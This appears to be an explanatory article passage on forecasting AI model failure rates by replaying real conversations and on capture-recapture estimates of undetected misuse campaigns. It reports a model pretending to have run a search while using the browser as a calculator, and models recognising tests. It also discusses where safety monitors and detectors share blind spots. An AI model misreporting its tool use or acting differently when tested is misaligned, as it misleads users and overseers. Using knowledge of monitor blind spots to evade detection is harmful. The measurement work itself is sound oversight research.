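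The method is best at predicting whether a common failure will become more or less frequent. Among forbidden kinds of content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts. It did less well against a forecast that simply assumes the new model will fail as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. But it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, where a provider most needs a forecast.

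Models also have trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in a replayed conversation only because it recognises a test.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

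Very rare failures are harder to measure. OpenAI says the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as Angell and colleagues do with answers.

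The researchers also run an automated audit to find new kinds of failure. They assume that it will detect any new kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to almost always appear that often, so that is the lowest rate they claim they can rule out. The formula for zero failures would give 0.0004%, but only if the audit could detect a new kind of failure from a single example.

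OpenAI later simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. According to OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model received a flag at the highest level. With zero flags at that level, the upper bound on their rate is about one in 18,000 tasks. This bound covers only the last turn of each task, and a monitor could miss misbehaviour even there. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in severe flags remained when the researchers excluded those tasks.

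OpenAI's documents describe different sampling methods. Williams and colleagues draw user turns, which gives long conversations more weight. The GPT-5.6 system card describes drawing conversations uniformly and replaying the final reply of each. Suppose nine in ten conversations have two turns and a failure rate of 5 per 100,000 turns, and the rest have 100 turns and a failure rate of 50. Drawing turns would give about 43 failures per 100,000, while drawing one turn from each conversation would give 9.5. If OpenAI drew conversations for GPT-5.6 and did not weight them by length, its figure of 8.6 is not strictly a rate per turn.

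### Why the simulation cannot forecast a campaign

If an actor collects X, Y and Z through three accounts, the simulation might include the request for X. The grader would see a harmless reply and pass it. The researchers remove identifiers linked to accounts before the analysis, which protects users but prevents anyone from tracing that request to the ones for Y and Z.

The sample also leaves out much of the traffic where campaigns are likely. The ChatGPT studies exclude API and Codex traffic, business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and everyone who opted out of having their data used to improve models. An operation like the one that split its intrusions into small jobs for a coding agent would fall outside the sample.

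Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages unchanged, even when the new model replies differently. A real actor who gets a refusal might reword the request or switch accounts, and one who gets a better answer might attempt something more ambitious. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they were estimating how often individual replies fail, so their result is limited evidence about actors who plan across conversations.

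A provider could adapt the method by replaying every conversation in a known campaign and checking whether the new model would still supply all the parts. The provider would have to keep the links between accounts, and would still learn nothing about campaigns it had not found.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 30% of the marked fish turn up in a later catch, that catch probably contains about 30% of all the fish. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to overlapping lists, such as hospital and police records of drug users. No one seems to have published a study applying the method to AI assistant traffic, but a provider with two separate ways of finding campaigns could try it.

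Suppose a content monitor finds 40 campaigns in a month of traffic. An analysis of payment records finds 30, including 12 of the monitor's 40. The payment analysis therefore found 30% of the campaigns known from the monitor. If it also found 30% of all campaigns, there must be about 100:

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂ = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of campaigns that each detector found, and *n*₁₂ is the number that both found. Together the detectors found 58 different campaigns, so about 42 remain undetected. Because the overlap is only 12, the total could plausibly be between about 65 and 130.

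The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, so that a campaign found by one is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. If the detectors tend to miss the same campaigns, the estimate will be too low. Suppose there are 200 campaigns, of which 100 are careless and 100 are careful enough to escape both detectors. The monitor finds 40 of the careless ones and the payment analysis finds 30, with 12 in common. The estimate is again 100, because the careful campaigns are not counted in any of the three numbers. If the detectors had drawn their 40 and 30 independently from all 200, they would have had about six in common, and the formula would have given the correct total of about 200.

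Detectors are likely to share blind spots. An operator who avoids suspicious wording probably also takes care with payment cards. Two monitors built on similar language models, or trained on the same past cases, would tend to miss the same campaigns. The overlap also grows if investigators use one detector's results to direct the other.

Other mistakes raise the estimate instead. If the provider bans every campaign as soon as the monitor finds it, the payment analysis may never detect it, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Both detectors should therefore work on the same stored records, with the bans left out of the comparison. Linkage errors, where the provider fails to recognise that both detectors found the same campaign, also raise the estimate. If the provider missed three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

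With more than two detectors, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but adding detectors doesn't reveal a campaign that none of them could find. Combining detectors that rely on different evidence helps more. For example, complaints from cheated guests could expose the rental fraud when a content monitor misses it. Both would still miss a campaign with harmless messages and no complaints from victims.

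A provider could also plant campaigns of its own to serve as the marked fish. If testers ran 40 harmless imitations and the monitor caught 12, its recall on them would be 30%. If it also caught 30 real campaigns, the estimated total of real campaigns would again be 100. This method doesn't require a second detector or guesses about which detections belong to the same campaign. But testers can only imitate campaigns they can imagine, and if real operators are harder to catch than the imitations, the estimate will again be too low.
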